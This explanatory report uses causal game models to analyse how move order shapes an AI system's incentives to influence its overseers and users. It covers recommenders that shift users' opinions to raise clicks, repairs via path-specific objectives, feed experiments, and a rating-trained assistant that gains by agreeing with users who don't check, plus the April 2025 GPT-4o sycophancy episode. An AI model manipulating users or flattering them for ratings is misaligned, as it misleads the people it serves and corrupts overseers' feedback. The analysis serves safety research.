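# Who observes whom: the order of moves between AI systems and human overseers in causal game models

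## Observation arrows, move order and incentives in causal games

A causal game is a mathematical model of several agents whose decisions affect one another. It is a graph in which each node stands for a quantity or a choice, and each arrow for a direct influence. Researchers in AI safety use such graphs to work out what an AI system that pursues a goal would have reason to do to the people around it, especially those who oversee it and may want to correct it. The answer depends on what each side stands to gain and on who sees whose decision before making their own. The modeller sets this order by drawing, reversing or leaving out a single arrow.

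### Nodes, arrows and decision rules

A causal game has three kinds of node. A chance node is a fact that no agent chooses, such as the weather or a person's temperament. A decision node is a choice made by one agent. A utility node is a payoff to one agent, and each agent tries to maximize the expected total of its own payoffs. An arrow into a chance or utility node means that the node's value depends on the value at the arrow's tail. An arrow into a decision node is an observation arrow, which means that the agent knows the value at the tail when it chooses.

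*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) uses a job market as its running example. A worker is either hard-working or lazy, knows which, and decides whether to go to university. A firm's automated hiring system observes the worker's education and decides whether to offer a job. Observation arrows therefore run from temperament to the worker's decision and from the worker's decision to the hiring decision. No arrow runs from temperament to the hiring decision, so the worker's temperament is private information. A worker gains 5 from a job, and a hard worker loses 1 by going to university while a lazy one loses 2. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one, and loses 1 by turning a hard worker away.

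An agent in a causal game picks a decision rule, which assigns an action to each thing the agent might observe. "Go to university if hard-working, otherwise don't" is a decision rule for the worker. A rule can also choose between actions at random. Once every decision node has a rule, the graph is an ordinary probability model, and we can compute the probability of each outcome and each agent's expected utility.

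The older form of this graph is the multi-agent influence diagram (MAID), which Daphne Koller and Brian Milch set out in *Multi-agent influence diagrams for representing and solving games* (2003). They extended influence diagrams, which decision analysts had built for a single decision-maker. In a MAID, the arrows between chance nodes need only reflect statistical dependence. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, required the arrows of single-agent diagrams to be causal and used the resulting diagrams to define several kinds of incentive. Hammond and colleagues then did the same for many agents. Their causal game must also correctly predict what would happen if an outside intervention forced a variable to a new value, whatever rules the agents adopt. Fox (2024), in *Causality and Strategic Reasoning*, arranges all these models in a grid by the number of agents and the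 strength of the causal questions. Determining whether an AI would try to influence its overseer requires the causal version, because influence is a causal notion.

### Three possible orders

The graph may not contain a cycle, because the model computes each variable from the variables that point into it. If the AI's decision A and the human's decision H each depended on the other, neither could be computed first. This leaves the modeller three options. An arrow from A to H gives the AI-first order, in which the human sees what the AI has done. An arrow from H to A gives the human-first order. With no arrow between them, the order is simultaneous. Real interactions go back and forth, so modellers usually split each side's conduct into several decision nodes and choose among the same three options for each pair.

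The order of moves here means the order of information, which can differ from the order in time. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (Vonk, Gonzalez Soto and Kononova, 2025) gives the example of a state that threatens to retaliate if an adversary attacks. The state makes its threat first, but the adversary cannot see whether the state has committed itself or is bluffing, so their decisions count as simultaneous. If the state is committed, both lose 1,000 if the adversary attacks; otherwise the state gets 1 and the adversary gets −1. If the state is bluffing, an attack gives the state −1 and the adversary 1; otherwise both get 0.

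A rule is a best response if no other rule would earn the agent more, given the rules everyone else is using. When every agent's rule is a best response to the others, the rules form a Nash equilibrium. If neither player randomizes, the simultaneous version of the deterrence game has two equilibria. In one the state commits and the adversary holds back, and in the other the state bluffs and the adversary attacks. The model gives no reason to expect one over the other.

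Adding an observation arrow lets the adversary see whether the state has committed or is bluffing. The adversary's rule must now specify a response to each case, and Vonk and colleagues count three Nash equilibria. In one of them, the adversary attacks no matter what, and the state, facing certain attack, bluffs. Each side is playing a best response, but the adversary's plan rests on an empty threat, because an adversary who actually met a committed state would rather hold back and lose 1 than attack and lose 1,000. Subgame perfect equilibrium excludes such threats by requiring best responses in every part of the game that can be solved separately, including parts that play never reaches. In the only equilibrium that meets this requirement, the adversary attacks only if the state is bluffing, so the state commits.

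Vonk and colleagues don't analyse the reversed arrow, but their payoffs are enough to work it out. Suppose the state sees whether the adversary has attacked before deciding whether to follow through. After an attack, the state gets −1,000 if it follows through and −1 if it backs down, so it backs down. The adversary foresees this and attacks. The state's payoff falls from 1 to −1 and the adversary's rises from −1 to 1, although neither side's preferences have changed. Going first is an advantage in this game, but in a guessing game, where one side wins by matching the other's choice, the side that went first would lose.

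### Reasons to influence and reasons to respond

An equilibrium gives a prediction for one set of payoffs. Safety researchers often want a less detailed result that holds more generally. They want to tell from the graph alone which variables an agent has any reason to influence and which it has any reason to take into account.

Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, supply definitions for both. Their example is a lecturer who decides whether to put a lecture online and cares about the students' test results. Putting it online changes attendance, and attendance changes results. The lecturer has a control incentive on attendance, and the definition runs as follows. Take the action the lecturer would actually choose, and some alternative action d. Work out the value X_d that a variable X would have taken under d. Then change X to that value while leaving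 the chosen action in place. There is a control incentive on X if, for every optimal rule, there is some observation o that can really occur and some d for which

E[utility with X changed to X_d | o] ≠ E[utility | o].

In other words, the agent's decision affects its payoff through X. On the graph, this requires a directed path (one that follows the arrows) from the decision through X to the agent's utility. Attendance lies on such a path, but student illness does not, because the lecturer's decision cannot make anyone well, even though that would be welcome. An earlier definition did not require that the agent be able to influence X, so a chess program always counted as having an incentive regarding its opponent's immediate resignation. Everitt and colleagues call the corrected notion an *instrumental* control incentive. A recommender system whose clicks depend on its users' opinions has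 such a path through those opinions.

A variable X has a response incentive if every optimal rule responds to it, meaning that forcing X to a different value would change what the agent does in at least some circumstances. Under Carey and colleagues' test, X must lead by a directed path to something the agent observes, the agent's decision must be able to affect its utility, and the observation must still carry information about that utility once the agent knows its own action and everything else it observes.

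That last clause relies on d-separation, a standard set of rules for when information travels along a path, whichever way the arrows point. If the path runs through a variable in a chain, or branches out from it as a common cause, knowing that variable closes the path. If two arrows on the path meet at a variable, the path is closed unless we know that variable or one of its effects. For example, a student's preparation and an exam's difficulty may be unrelated, but once we know the mark, learning that the exam was easy makes it less likely that the student prepared well.

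Everitt and colleagues consider a university that predicts applicants' grades from their gender and their high school. They assume that race affects which school an applicant attended, that the school affects the grade, and that gender affects neither. There is then a response incentive on race through the school, even though race is not an input to the predictor. There is none on gender, which is an input. Removing the school from the inputs also removes the incentive on race.

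Both tests are exact only in a limited sense. They rule out an incentive, whatever the numbers, when the required path is missing. When the path is present, they show only that some set of numbers would produce the incentive, which the numbers in the case at hand may not do. A missing arrow is therefore much stronger evidence that there is no incentive than a present arrow is that there is one.

### Applying the tests to an AI and a human

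The proofs of both criteria cover graphs with a single decision, but an AI and an overseer make at least two. The usual workaround is to fix the human's decision rule in advance. This turns H into a chance node whose probabilities are given by that rule, leaving the AI as the only decision-maker.

When the AI moves first, it can have a control incentive on the human's decision H whenever H affects its payoff, through the path A → H → AI's utility. It cannot have a response incentive on H, because H comes after its own decision A. When the human moves first, no path leads from A to H, so the AI cannot have a control incentive on H. It can have a response incentive if H carries information about its payoff, either because H changes that payoff directly or because H reflects something the human knows and the AI does not. An optimal AI has no reason to follow an instruction that does neither.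 When the two move simultaneously, the AI has neither incentive on H, even if its payoff depends heavily on what the human does.

This result is tidy largely because it holds the human's rule fixed. People adjust, and the job market example shows how much that can matter. In that example, half of all workers are hard-working. In one equilibrium, nobody goes to university and the firm hires everyone. Because the hiring system never encounters a graduate, its rule for graduates can be anything, including "reject". If a worker is then forced to attend university without the firm's knowledge, the system rejects the worker, whose expected payoff is −1.5, the average cost of studying. If the firm instead learns, before setting its rule, that all workers will attend, it hires graduates (an average gain of 0.5, against an average loss of 0.5 for rejecting them), and the worker's expected payoff is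 3.5. The intervention on the worker is the same in both cases. Hammond and colleagues call unannounced interventions *post-policy* and announced ones *pre-policy*, and they attribute the difference to what the agents know when they choose, rather than to the chronological order of play.

A fixed-rule analysis of an AI and its overseer is post-policy in this sense. It identifies what the AI could gain by acting differently while the human keeps applying the same plan, but not how the human would revise that plan on learning what sort of AI this is. This gap exists even when the human moves first. A person who knows the AI's general habits may give it different instructions even though no arrow runs from A to H, because an observation arrow represents knowledge of an action rather than of a rule. The analyst must also decide where the fixed rule comes from. If it comes from an equilibrium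 and the game has several, the incentives may differ from one to the next.

### Whose rule matters to whom

Koller and Milch's notion of strategic relevance deals with adaptation directly. One agent's rule is strategically relevant to another's if changing only that rule can stop a best rule for the other agent from being best. *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2021) explains this with two autonomous taxis that choose in turn between an expensive and a cheap hotel. The second taxi sees where the first has stopped and needs to know nothing more about it. The first taxi, however, would choose better if it knew the second one's plan. For instance, if the second will always go to the expensive hotel, the first should take the cheap one.

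We can test mechanically on the graph whether the AI's rule is relevant to the human. We add a node R, with an arrow into A, to represent the rule the AI has adopted. The rule is relevant if any open path connects R to the payoffs that the human's decision can affect, given the human's own action and everything the human sees. The results below come from running this test in both directions, for games in which each side's action affects both payoffs.

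| Order | Can the AI's best rule depend on the human's rule? | Can the human's best rule depend on the AI's rule? |
|---|---|---|
| AI-first, no hidden facts | Yes | No |
| Human-first, no hidden facts | No | Yes |
| Simultaneous | Yes | Yes |
| AI-first, with a fact that only the AI sees and that matters to the human | Yes | Yes |

When the AI moves first and there are no hidden facts, the path to check for the human is R → A → human's utility, where R is the AI's decision rule. This path is closed because the human sees A, the middle of the chain. For the AI, the path is R → H → AI's utility, where R is now the human's decision rule. This path is open because the AI does not see H. The AI's best rule therefore depends on the human's rule, but not the other way round, so the game can be solved backwards by finding the human's best reply to each possible AI action and then the AI's best action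 given those replies. If the human moves first and the AI sees H, the same procedure starts with the AI's replies. In simultaneous order, neither side sees the other's action, so both paths are open and the two rules have to be found together.

The last row is more complicated because the leader, here the AI, has private information. Let T be a fact that affects the human's payoff and that the AI observes but the human does not. This adds the path R → A ← T → human's utility. Two arrows meet at A, so the path opens because the human observes A. Less formally, the human has to infer the hidden fact from the action, and what an action reveals depends on the rule that produced it. For example, a degree is evidence of diligence only if diligent people are more likely to get one. A fact that only the human sees does not open such a path when the AI moves first, because the AI's action does not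 depend on it.

Mutual dependence also weakens the predictions. Hammond and colleagues' 2021 definition of subgame perfection for MAIDs splits off parts of the graph to which nothing outside is relevant. If each agent's rule is relevant to the other's, no smaller part contains just one of the decisions, so the refinement rules out little. For example, the job market game with half the workers hard-working has three families of equilibria. The worker's expected payoff is 5 when nobody studies, 4 when some of the hard workers do, and 3.5 when everyone does. An analyst should likewise expect several possible outcomes, and no principle inside the model for choosing among them, when modelling an AI that has private information and acts before a human.

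### Manipulation and signalling

The control incentive on H presupposes that the human's choice varies with what the AI does. Pfeffer and Gal (2007) approached the question of why it would from the acting agent's side. In *On the Reasoning Patterns of Agents in Games*, they asked what must hold for an agent to care about its decision at all, and found four patterns. In one, direct effect, the agent's action changes its own payoff without passing through anyone else's decision. Two of the other three give an agent a reason to care about being observed.

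The first is manipulation. The AI's action changes what is good for the human, the human sees this and acts accordingly, and the human's response benefits the AI. For instance, an AI that completes the expensive half of a project makes approving the other half more attractive to whoever decides. The term is technical and does not imply deception, so a generous offer made openly would count.

In signalling, the AI knows something that the human would like to know, and it chooses its action to influence what the human will conclude from it. The action need not change the human's payoffs in any other way, just as the hiring firm in the job-market example gets nothing from the degree itself.

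*Identifying reasoning patterns in games* (Antos and Pfeffer, 2012) gives an algorithm for identifying the patterns from the graph. Manipulation, signalling and the remaining pattern, revealing-denying, all require a directed path from the agent's decision to the other agent's decision. In revealing-denying, an agent controls whether another gets access to some piece of information. In a game with one decision on each side, deleting the arrow from A to H therefore leaves the AI with only direct effect. This agrees with the conclusion from control incentives, and it does not require anyone to fix the human's rule beforehand.

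Pfeffer and Gal's proof that the four patterns cover every case assumes that agents play well-distinguishing strategies, which never treat two observations differently unless the difference matters to the agent's payoff. At least one Nash equilibrium always satisfies this condition, but others may not. *Using Reasoning Patterns to Simplify Games* (Antos and Pfeffer, 2008) describes a card game with an equilibrium that the patterns miss. An informant sees whether a card is high, middle or low and reports to a guesser, but may lie. The guesser wins $30 for a correct guess. The informant gets $10 if the guess is high, $5 if it is middle and $1 if it is low. Because the informant's payoff doesn't depend on the card itself, no pattern applies, and the theory predicts that the guesser will ignore the report and guess at random. But in another equilibrium, the informant always says "high" and the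 guesser always believes it. The guesser loses nothing, since "high" is as good a guess as any, and the informant gets $10 every time, compared with an average of about $5.33 under random guessing.

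## A recommender system and its user, with the order reversed

In the AI-first order, a recommender system chooses posts, the user reads them, and the user's clicks determine the system's payoff. The system can get more clicks by finding posts that suit the user's opinions or by changing those opinions to fit the posts it shows. Letting the user choose first removes some of the system's ways of influencing the user, but not all of them.

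### The path through the user's opinions

Everitt and colleagues draw the problem as a graph with one decision, which posts to show. The user has original opinions, and the system observes a model of them. Reading the posts turns the original opinions into influenced opinions. Clicks, the system's utility node, depend on both the posts and the influenced opinions.

Two directed paths therefore lead from the posts to the clicks. On the direct path, the user clicks on a post because it is interesting. The other path runs through the user's influenced opinions and gives the system a control incentive on them. For example, an emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict, in which case posts that stir strong emotions would raise the click rate. The system has no control incentive on the original opinions, because the posts cannot change them.

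Everitt and colleagues propose to fix this by rewarding the system for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the user's original opinions, instead of for actual clicks. The influenced opinions then no longer affect the system's utility, so the control incentive on them disappears. The system still gains by showing posts the user would like, because the posts affect the predicted clicks.

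Koen Holtman gave an example in the comments on Armstrong and Gorman's *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021). A system lines up five posts, and the user must click a link to reach each one or else leaves the site. The user clicks on each cat post with probability 0.5. They click on the first panda post with probability 0.4, but reading it makes them so fond of pandas that they click on every later panda post. Five panda posts therefore bring 0.4 × 5 = 2 clicks on average, and five cat posts bring about 0.97, so a system that maximizes clicks shows pandas. The repaired system uses the original probability of 0.4 for every panda post, so it predicts about 0.66 clicks from the panda sequence and shows cats.

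Holtman doubted that a real platform could apply the repair so cleanly. The repair needs a fairly accurate model of each person's original opinions, but real systems pool clicks from many users, which makes opinions before exposure harder to separate from opinions after it. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the predictor on posts offered individually. Holtman replied that using only one post per user would keep the original opinions separate but discard most of the data. And if every available post changes opinions, the system will change them whichever post it selects.

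### When the system cannot learn what the original user would do

Armstrong and Gorman raise a deeper objection with the example of a mobile game in which a system picks each new player's opponent and profits when the player buys equipment. A beginner who loses to someone with an expensive weapon may decide that the weapon won the match, and buy one. To remove the system's incentive to exploit this, the designers reward it for the purchases it predicts from the player's original ranking of the weapons.

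Suppose first that the opponent can carry a plain sword or an equally good but flashier and more expensive one. Losing to either teaches the beginner the same swordplay, but losing to the flashy sword also distorts the beginner's ranking of the swords. The system has data on many players who know some swordplay and rank the swords correctly, so it can predict that such a player buys the cheaper one. It therefore gains nothing by choosing the opponent with the flashy sword.

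If the flashy sword is replaced with a mace, losing to it distorts the beginner's ranking and also teaches the beginner how to use a mace. These two changes always occur together, so the system has no data on players who have learned to use a mace but still rank the weapons correctly. All of its data therefore fit two explanations of why players buy maces. The repair works if the system attributes the purchases to the distorted ranking. But if it attributes them to the new skill, restoring the original ranking doesn't change its prediction, and it keeps promoting the mace.

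Armstrong and Gorman expect this problem whenever the variable the designers want to protect shares information with another variable that the repair leaves alone. News feeds seem likely to have it, since an article about immigration can change both what readers know about the subject and what they think of it. More data may supply the missing combination, but only from unusual people. In the game, it might come from an artist who never notices which weapon is stronger and buys the mace for its looks. The system would then base its treatment of every player on the artist's behaviour.

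In the comments, Everitt's side agreed that a system without a control incentive on a variable can still influence it as a side effect. Armstrong answered that the danger went further, because the system can learn to behave as if it were manipulating the variable on purpose. The mace example supports Armstrong. The theorem about incentives applies to a system that is optimal for the redrawn graph, which a system that has learned the wrong explanation of its data is not.

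### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, turn the repair into a general method. They call part of an environment *delicate* if designers would struggle to specify what they want from it and if deliberate action could easily harm it. A person's political beliefs are an example. Let Z be the delicate part, a an action the system is considering, and ā some default action. An ordinary system maximizes

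E[utility under a, with Z as it would be after a].

Under a path-specific objective, the system maximizes

E[utility under a, with Z as it would be after ā].

Everything except Z still responds to the system's action. The system therefore gets no credit for clicks it obtains by changing Z and has no control incentive on Z.

Designers must decide what to use for "Z as it would be after ā". They can freeze Z at its present value, which Farquhar and colleagues show is equivalent to the earlier repair. They can write a rule for how opinions drift on their own. Or they can simulate a trustworthy default policy and use the opinions it would produce, which Farquhar and colleagues consider the most principled option.

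A toy example shows how this behaviour differs from leaving Z alone. An agent earns 1 for reaching an ice-cream cone by a long path and 10 by a short path, but a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and earns 10. An agent with a path-specific objective evaluates every plan as though the person will stay put, so it takes the long path. If the person falls into the river by accident, however, it takes the short path, because it responds to changes in Z even though it has no reason to cause them.

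Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method in a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Simulated users grew more interested in the topics they saw, and those who received good recommendations returned more often. The path-specific objective slowed but did not stop the drift in preferences, with little loss of accuracy. Even a recommender that picked articles at random caused some drift. Accurate recommendations cause more because they repeatedly show people the same topics.

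The method therefore makes a system safe only if the delicate variable is also *stable*, meaning that influence without a motive is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues treat Armstrong and Gorman's objection as a failure of stability. They give the example of a user for whom the most interesting posts are also radicalizing, and they leave the problem to future work. Beyond a single time step, no experiment can determine these path-specific effects without extra assumptions, which designers can build into a simulator but may not be able to justify for real people. Path-specific objectives specify more precisely what the system should ignore, but they don't provide a way to learn what a person with unchanged opinions would have done.

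Retraining can also bring an incentive back. In a post in the series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, Everitt, Fox and colleagues warn that the path test can miss an incentive when another part of the model adapts. They describe a training method in which an "actor" chooses actions and a "critic" scores them. The actor's payoff is the score, so no path leads from its action through the environment to its payoff. But the critic learns to predict real rewards, so the actor behaves as if it were trying to control the environment. By the same reasoning, a recommender rewarded for predicted clicks could regain its incentive if engineers kept retraining the predictor on users whose opinions had shifted.

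### Making the user a player

So far the user has had opinions but made no decisions. Suppose the user now decides how long to stay. In the following game, invented for this report, the system chooses a useful or a gripping feed, and the user chooses a short or a long visit. Each cell gives the system's payoff, then the user's.

| | Short visit | Long visit |
|---|---|---|
| Useful feed | 1, 3 | 3, 2 |
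| Gripping feed | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |

The user most wants to find something useful and leave. A gripping feed gives a little pleasure, but only to users who stay. The system earns more from long visits, and most when the feed is also gripping.

In the AI-first order, the user sees the feed before deciding how long to stay. The user does best with a short visit if the feed is useful (a payoff of 3 rather than 2) and a long one if it is gripping (1 rather than 0). The system therefore gets 1 from showing the useful feed and 4 from showing the gripping one, so it shows the gripping feed. This is manipulation in Pfeffer and Gal's technical sense, because the gripping feed makes staying the better choice for the user.

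In the human-first order, the user sets a timer that will close the app, and the system sees the setting before it builds the feed. The system's best reply to a short visit is a useful feed (a payoff of 1 against 0), and its best reply to a long visit is a gripping feed (4 against 3). Given these replies, the user gets 3 from a short visit and 1 from a long one, and so sets the timer for a short visit.

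If neither side sees the other's choice, both of these outcomes are equilibria. In a third equilibrium, each side chooses between its two options with equal probability. The user then expects a payoff of 1.5 from either length of visit, and the system expects 2 from either feed, so neither gains by changing.

| Order | Equilibrium outcome | System, user | Who has a control incentive on the other's choice? |
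|---|---|---|---|
| AI-first | Gripping feed, long visit | 4, 1 | The system |
| Human-first | Useful feed, short visit | 1, 3 | The user |
| Simultaneous | Gripping and long | 4, 1 | Neither |
| | Useful and short | 1, 3 | Neither |
| | Even mixture by each side | 2, 1.5 | Neither |

The first two rows of the table give the subgame perfect equilibrium, and their last column holds the other side's rule fixed at its equilibrium value. In the AI-first row, the system chooses a gripping feed and the user makes a long visit. A useful feed would have produced a short visit. Combining that short visit with the gripping feed lowers the system's payoff from 4 to 0, so the system has a control incentive on the length of the visit. In the human-first row, the user chooses a short visit. A long visit would have brought a gripping feed, and combining that feed with the short visit lowers the user's payoff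 from 3 to 0. The user therefore has a control incentive on the feed, and the system has none on the visit.

Whichever side moves first gets its favourite outcome. No order of moves leads to a long visit to a useful feed, even though this would give the system 3 and the user 2, which is more than either gets in the coin-toss equilibrium. The user would always prefer to cut the visit short, and the system would always prefer to switch to the gripping feed.

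The user's advantage in going first also depends on the system having a reason to adjust to the user's choice. Suppose the system received 2 rather than 0 from a gripping feed with a short visit. It would then show the gripping feed whatever the user did, the user would stay for a long visit, and all three orders would give the same result.

### A policy that the user expects

With the original payoffs, the game has another Nash equilibrium when the human moves first. In it, the system's rule is to choose "gripping" whatever the timer says. A user who expects this sets a long visit, which gives the user 1 rather than 0. The system then gets 4, its highest possible payoff. Neither side gains by changing its rule, and the outcome is the same as when the system moves first.

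Subgame perfection rules this equilibrium out because it relies on an empty threat. If the user set a short visit, the gripping feed would give the system a payoff of 0 and the useful feed a payoff of 1, so a system choosing after the user would show the useful feed. A user who understands this can ignore the threat. When the AI moves first, it is the user who could make an empty threat, to leave early whatever the feed. This would make the useful feed the system's best choice, but a user who was actually shown a gripping feed would rather stay.

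The argument against "always gripping" assumes that the system can choose again once it sees the timer. A real ranking system may not be able to. Its developer trains it, releases it to millions of people and leaves it running, and the users learn from experience how it behaves. Suppose, then, that the developer chooses the system's rule and the user knows the rule before setting the timer. There are four deterministic rules:

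- "Always useful" leads to a short visit and pays the system 1.
- "Useful for short visits, gripping for long ones" also leads to a short visit and pays 1.
- "Gripping for short visits, useful for long ones" leads to a long visit with a useful feed and pays 3.
- "Always gripping" leads to a long visit and pays 4.

A developer who wants to maximize the system's payoff chooses "always gripping". The system still sees the user's choice before acting, but the developer committed it to this rule before the user chose, so the result is the same as when the AI moves first.

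When the user moves first, the system therefore cannot influence the user through its actions, but it can still do so through a policy that the user expects, provided the user is fairly sure of that policy. For example, a user might think the system is either committed to "always gripping" or free to give its best reply. A long visit is worth 1 to the user in both cases, while a short visit is worth 3 if the system is free and 0 if it is committed. The user chooses the long visit only if they put the probability of commitment above two-thirds.

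### What it means for the user to go first

With a search engine, the human moves first. The user types a query, and the system receives it before choosing the results. The order is similar when users state a preference before the system builds a feed, or choose which kind of feed to see. In 2023, for instance, X let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed.

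Researchers have built tools that let users specify much more. In *Bonsai* (2025), users list what a feed should always show and what it should show more often. The software scores posts against the list and combines that score with measures of recency and engagement. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes a feed with a slider for each of the values in the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as achievement and humility. *PILOT* (2025), a tool for the social network Bluesky, accepts rules and plain-language requests as well as quick reactions to posts. Users move first when they write a rule in advance, but they react to a post only after the system has shown it, and the post may have shaped their reaction.

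Platforms that infer preferences from behaviour have the same problem when they interpret reactions. *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values* (Petrova, 2026) reports on research that found X's algorithm favoured posts that conflict with users' stated values. The researchers suggest this may happen because users reply to posts they dislike. An angry reply is a response to what the system has already shown, so a system that treats it as a request for more wrongly assumes that the user moved first.

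Stating a preference in advance does not guarantee a better feed either. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), participants were interviewed about what they wanted to see, added new preferences, and approved the resulting specifications. Yet they did not prefer the feeds built from the interviews to feeds built from short descriptions they had written themselves. The paper attributes this to how the specifications were translated into feeds. A short description implicitly gives priority to the few things it mentions, which can get lost in a long one.

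Some users would rather let the system lead. According to YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*, 46% of Americans prefer chronological feeds and 26% prefer algorithmic ones, but among the heaviest users, 38% prefer chronological feeds and 44% algorithmic ones. We cannot tell from the survey whether heavy use leads to this preference or the reverse.

The order rarely stays fixed for long, because a user who makes a choice before seeing one set of posts has already seen many others. Search results can prompt the next query, and a recommended post can lead someone to follow an account whose posts then appear in their chronological feed.

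### Field experiments on feeds and attitudes

The control incentive in the recommender graph requires that posts change opinions and that the changed opinions affect clicks. Recent field experiments provide evidence mainly on whether posts change opinions.

The political effects of switching feeds can depend on the direction of the switch. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in the summer of 2023, and 4,965 people completed the study. Among those who had used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm moved an index of attitudes to policies and current events by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21) and increased engagement with the platform by 0.14 standard deviations. Among those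 who had used the algorithm, switching it off moved the attitude index by only 0.02 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Neither switch changed party loyalty or affective polarization (the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one).

Gauthier and colleagues found that the accounts people followed probably explain the asymmetry. After seven weeks with the algorithm, former users of the chronological feed followed a larger number of conservative political activists. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher in their chronological feeds than in the feeds of users who had never switched. People who left the algorithm kept following the same accounts. Returning to the chronological feed formally restores the human-first order, but what the algorithm showed earlier has partly shaped the list of accounts the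 user follows.

This could also explain why a large experiment on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election found no political effect from replacing algorithmic feeds with chronological ones. The explanation is uncertain because only about 1,200 participants in the X experiment had started with the chronological feed, and people who choose that feed may differ from other users in ways the researchers did not measure.

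Changing the content of an algorithmic feed can affect polarization even when switching the algorithm on or off does not. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, ran a ten-day experiment with 1,256 users of X during the 2024 US presidential campaign. They first reported it in 2024 as *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*. A browser extension sent each participant's feed to a language model, which identified posts expressing hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes. The extension left the feeds unchanged for three days, then moved such posts down for some people and added more for others.

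Participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party on a scale from 0 to 100 degrees. Those who saw less hostile material were 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and those who saw more were 2.48 degrees colder than theirs (0.17 to 4.79). Both intervals come close to zero, but the effects run in opposite directions, as expected if the posts caused them. About three-quarters of the participants noticed no effect on their experience of X. They saw the posts but not the rule that selected them, so they had little reason to change their habits in response to the rule.

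Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in visits, time spent, likes or reposts. This matters because a recommender has an incentive to make people more hostile only if their hostility increases their activity. The experiment was too small to rule out a slight effect on engagement, and it did not separate the effect of the posts' appeal from the effect of changed opinions.

A longer experiment found similarly small effects. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, assigned 9,386 desktop users of Facebook, Reddit and X to their normal feeds or to one of five alternative ranking methods for six months around the 2024 election. Some of the methods promoted posts with constructive qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and another added news from a range of credible sources. Taken together, the alternatives reduced an index of affective polarization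 by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's ratings of the two parties narrowed by about 1.5 degrees, equivalent to about two and a half years of the average increase in the United States. This is modest evidence, because the result was just inside the 5% significance threshold in a study with ten preregistered outcomes, although the estimates for all five methods were in the same direction.

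Here too, polarization and the platforms' interests had no simple relationship. Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X. Users of the alternative feeds also reported slightly worse experiences, by 0.038 standard deviations, mainly because of the added news and a method that showed posts challenging political stereotypes. Stray and colleagues think six months gave people time to adjust to the new feeds. If so, their estimates include some of the adaptation that an analysis with fixed user behaviour leaves out.

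None of these experiments changed the feed for everyone on a platform, so the people who write posts had little reason to write differently. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that writers learn what spreads when posts are ranked by engagement, which gradually changes the supply of posts available to every reader. Stray and colleagues expect their methods to reduce polarization more if a whole platform adopted them, partly because journalists, politicians and other prominent authors would adapt to the new ranking.

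## Chat assistants trained on their users' ratings

A chat assistant that learns from its users' ratings also moves first. It answers, the user reacts, and the reaction determines its reward. The recommender's designers could in principle calculate its reward as though the user's opinions had stayed the same. That does not work here, because developers want the assistant to learn from the user's judgement of the answer.

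### Two incentives that share an arrow

In this game, the assistant sees the user's message and chooses an answer A. The user reads the answer and chooses a rating H, which is the assistant's payoff. Training repeats the game many times, making highly rated answers more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. The analysis applies even if the assistant doesn't plan, because training pushes its decision rule towards the one a ratings maximizer would choose.

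Every path from the answer to the payoff runs through the user's judgement, so the assistant has a control incentive on that judgement. Developers want part of this incentive, because a correct and clear answer earns a good rating by leading the user to judge it well. But an answer can also earn a good rating by flattering the user, agreeing with a mistake or hiding a failure. We could draw the answer's quality and its appeal as separate nodes, but the user gives a single rating that combines them. Appeal counts for more when users ask about things they cannot easily check, as they often do.

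If a path-specific objective protected the user's judgement, every answer would get the same rating, and the assistant would learn nothing.

In the following example, invented for this report, users are mistaken about some fact. Each cell shows the probability that the user gives a thumbs-up.

| | Assistant corrects the user | Assistant agrees with the user |
|---|---|---|
| User who checks the answer | 1 | 0 |
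| User who does not check | 0.3 | 0.8 |

If 40% of users check, correcting everyone earns 0.58 on average and agreeing with everyone earns 0.48, so honesty is rewarded more. If fewer than a third check, agreement is rewarded more. An assistant that can tell which users check does better than either policy by correcting them and agreeing with the rest, which earns 0.88 when 40% check. This requires an observation arrow from the user's character to the answer, meaning that the assistant has information about the user from the conversation, a stored memory or a user profile. With that information, it gains by misleading the users who don't check, however few they are.

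### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model it then used in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the fullest account of the episode.

OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mixture of reward signals for such things as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes intended to make better use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably increased sycophancy further.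 It called this an early assessment and published no experiment separating the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, but none of them measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users. In terms of the graph, the user trial measured the assistant's influence on ratings a second time. If a model earns good ratings by pleasing people, more ratings will only confirm that it pleases them.

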